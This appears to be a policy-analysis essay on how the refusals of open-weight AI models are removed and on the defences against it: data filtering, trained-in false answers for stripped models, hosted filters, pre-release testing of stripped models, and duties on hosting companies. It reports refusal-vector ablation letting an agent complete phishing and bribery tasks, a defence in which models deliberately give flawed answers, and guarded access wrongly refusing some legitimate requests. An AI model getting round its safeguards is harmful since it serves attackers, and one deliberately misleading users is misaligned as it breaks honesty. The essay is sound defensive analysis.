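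Filtering is more likely to work for specialised skills, such as evading antivirus software or escaping a browser's sandbox, because fewer documents describe them. But an attacker could still give the model a published analysis, as O'Brien's team did with passages about biology. The attacker could also find material for retraining more easily than in biology, since GitHub allows code that someone could use to develop malware.

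A developer can also teach a model attack skills through practice instead of documents, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Filtering the initial training text would not remove these skills, so the developer would have to leave out the practice, which would also make the model less useful for defence.

A developer can filter its training data and still release a model capable of writing parts of ransomware. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data for its gpt-oss models, yet one of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the scripts for PromptLock, the university ransomware prototype. The newspaper doesn't say what OpenAI removed, so filtering might still work for malware.

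Another objection, from Ethayarajh in the same article, was that models that had never seen dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using them for "malicious purposes". He doubted that leaving out harmful data would turn a model into "a goody two-shoes".

Two other studies partly support him. O'Brien and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering toxic and other harmful text out of the training data sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. A programming model trained without malware might likewise miss the purpose of a disguised request, and it would be less help to an analyst examining an infected computer. However, this objection applies mainly to the original model. Once someone has removed the refusals, the model no longer declines requests it recognises as malicious, so its lack of knowledge about malware matters more than whether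 it can recognise them.

Researchers could test filtering directly by training two programming models on data that differed only in its security content, removing both models' refusals and running the malware they wrote. If the filtered model's malware worked nearly as often as the other model's, filtering would offer little protection.

### False answers for anyone who strips the model

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defence that assumes attackers will succeed in removing refusals. The developer trains the model to behave normally as released but to give false answers after someone removes its refusals. The false answers are fluent and confident but get a crucial detail wrong. Some answers would still be correct, but an attacker could not easily tell which.

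Russinovich, of Microsoft, tested the idea on eight open-weight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. When those seven were stripped, 51 to 90 percent of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in stripped models without the defence.

A language model checked the answers for flaws. A human expert who re-examined a sample confirmed 86 percent of the flaws the model had reported, but also found many it had missed. The model missed more flaws in the undefended models' answers, so correcting for its errors roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defense.

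The defence has several costs:

- Innocent people could receive the false answers. Someone who downloads a stripped model for a novel or for research would get no warning that it had learned to mislead. Russinovich says that developers would have to disclose the defence. Some defended models also became slightly less accurate about harmless laboratory procedures.
- A false answer can be more dangerous than a true one. An audit judged that 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 percent of ordinary flawed answers.
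- Persistent attackers can still recover correct information. Repeated attempts produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the requests tested on one model and 62.5 percent on another.
- The defence does nothing against jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. It also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, so it comes too late for the released versions of Llama and GLM-5.3.

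The idea is probably weaker still for malware, which Russinovich did not test, because it relies on mistakes taking a lot of time or money to discover. A false chemical procedure may waste weeks and costly materials, but someone with a broken program can often run it, see an error within seconds, and then have the model help fix it.

Some programming errors would be harder to notice. Ransomware might lock files convincingly but use encryption that a security company could undo for the victims. A different error might destroy the key, so victims would lose their files even if they paid. A model developer who wanted to mislead criminals this way would have to make the first error much more likely than the second.

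### Filters, monitoring and vetted access

Hosted models have further protections that don't depend on the weights. A filter can block a harmful request before it reaches the model, or a harmful answer before it reaches the customer, even when the model would have complied. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. Such filters may partly explain why simple techniques that often defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards never worked on Claude.

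A provider that monitors requests can catch misuse that becomes clear only over many of them, then close the account. Attackers can still do harm before they are banned, or largely escape notice, as the hacker in Ethiopia did.

Vetted access means checking customers before they can use a model. Anthropic currently restricts access to Claude Mythos 5 in this way and offers the public Claude Fable 5 with heavy guardrails. Defenders who qualify can use a model that would be risky to offer to everyone, and criminals have to steal or borrow access to it. The downside is that members of the public have some legitimate requests refused by mistake.

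These three protections work only while the weights stay on the provider's servers, as Z.ai's two-week restriction on GLM-5.3 showed. If a thief copied the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic's filters and customer checks would not work on that copy either. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add filters, but they cover only the version on its servers.

### Why original models are an imperfect baseline

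Comparisons between a modified model and its original can be misleading if the original was already willing to help. One chat model from Mistral AI scored 0.64 on Hossain and colleagues' harmfulness scale before they tampered with it. In its original form, the smallest Qwen model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested answered 73 percent of the questions about cyberattacks, although its knowledge score of 34 percent was not far above guessing.

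Whether a model refuses also depends on how testers use it. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) tested the original Llama 3.1 70B on 28 harmful tasks, including bribery and phishing. When they asked for advice in an ordinary chat, the model refused every time. When they connected it to tools such as email, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet, and told it to carry out the same tasks itself, it completed 18, refused seven and failed at the other three.

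After the researchers removed the refusals, the agent completed 26 of the 28 tasks, 29 percentage points more than the original agent. Comparing this result with the chat results instead would show a 93-point increase and overstate the effect of removing the refusals.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model is more than two years old, the set of tasks was small, and for some tasks the only evidence of success was the agent's own report. But newer models can show a similar split, as when GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of its exploit-writing tasks. Testing only with chat questions may therefore greatly overstate how much an attacker gains from an uncensored agent.

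Which hosted model to compare against also depends on the customer. A criminal with an ordinary account would be choosing between a modified GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 with its guardrails. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 shows how far it trails a leading model in ability, but most criminals don't have access to Mythos 5.

### Testing before release

If users can remove a model's refusals, tests of the intact model don't show how it will behave afterward. In 2024, Lermen and colleagues proposed testing models with their safeguards removed. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that they had found no public sign of leading open-weight developers doing this thoroughly. Meta's policy of typically assessing a version without safety measures partly addresses this gap.

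Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing the guardrails from their own models and publish the results. If the guardrails can be removed and the model has dangerous abilities, the group suggests a controlled release or none at all.

Regulators would learn little from the first half of that test, because every model that Hossain and colleagues tried would fail it. Regulators would have to base their decision on what the stripped model can do. For malware, testers would need to run the programs it writes in an isolated laboratory and compare them with what existing models and tools provide.

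Deciding which abilities should block a model's release would be difficult. A rule against models that can write a simple password stealer could stop most capable programming models, including many already in use. Blocking only those that can write reliable exploits for current browsers would affect far fewer models, but would still allow those that write ordinary malware. Publishing test results is also risky, because criminals could use detailed evidence of dangerous abilities to choose which model to download.

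Many companies oppose any limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July against possible US restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed it within days of its publication, but Anthropic did not. Masnick argues that holding back open-weight models would damage the wider AI industry more than the models themselves would. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, while Anthropic sells access to hosted ones, so both have money at stake.

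Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, suspects that fear of open-weight models has at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. That is a reason to examine the motives behind a proposed rule, but those motives don't affect how safe the models are.

Other arguments for openness don't depend on anyone's profits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told MIT Technology Review that the clearest one is preventing a mass concentration of power. Sirisha Rambhatla, a researcher on the 21-model study, says that open-weight models remain essential for research and accountability. Her study depended on them, since outsiders can't modify the weights of a hosted model.

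A national rule would also have limited reach. Akerman expects policymakers in the US, the EU and the UK to reconsider whether to control the distribution of open-weight models as they do other technology with civilian and military uses. But several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and a developer there could publish a model that a Western regulator had rejected. Even if a ban kept a new model from being released, people could still use the older ones.

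### Duties on hosting companies

Tech Against Terrorism also wants obligations for the companies between the developer and the user, including sites that distribute models, data centres that rent out computers, and services that run models for customers. It thinks the services that run models are especially well placed to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale.

Such a duty would matter most for the largest models, because most people need another company's computers to run them, and that company could intervene. A modified model with 8 billion parameters can run on an ordinary home computer without a hosting company.

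The companies also differ in what they can see. A service that runs the model itself knows which model it is and could screen the requests. A data centre that rents out an empty machine may not know what its customer has installed, and finding out could mean searching private data. That would be a serious intrusion for a hospital or bank that rents such a machine to keep its data private. A reasonable rule would require more of the service than of the data centre.

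Sites that distribute models would have to judge files that have both good and bad uses, as GitHub already does with code. Requiring them to remove every uncensored model would hinder legitimate research and defence, and criminals could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

A narrower duty could cover models that uploaders openly advertise for attacks and repositories that contain malware. Uploaders could still rewrite their descriptions to avoid it, but their models would then be harder for inexperienced criminals to find.
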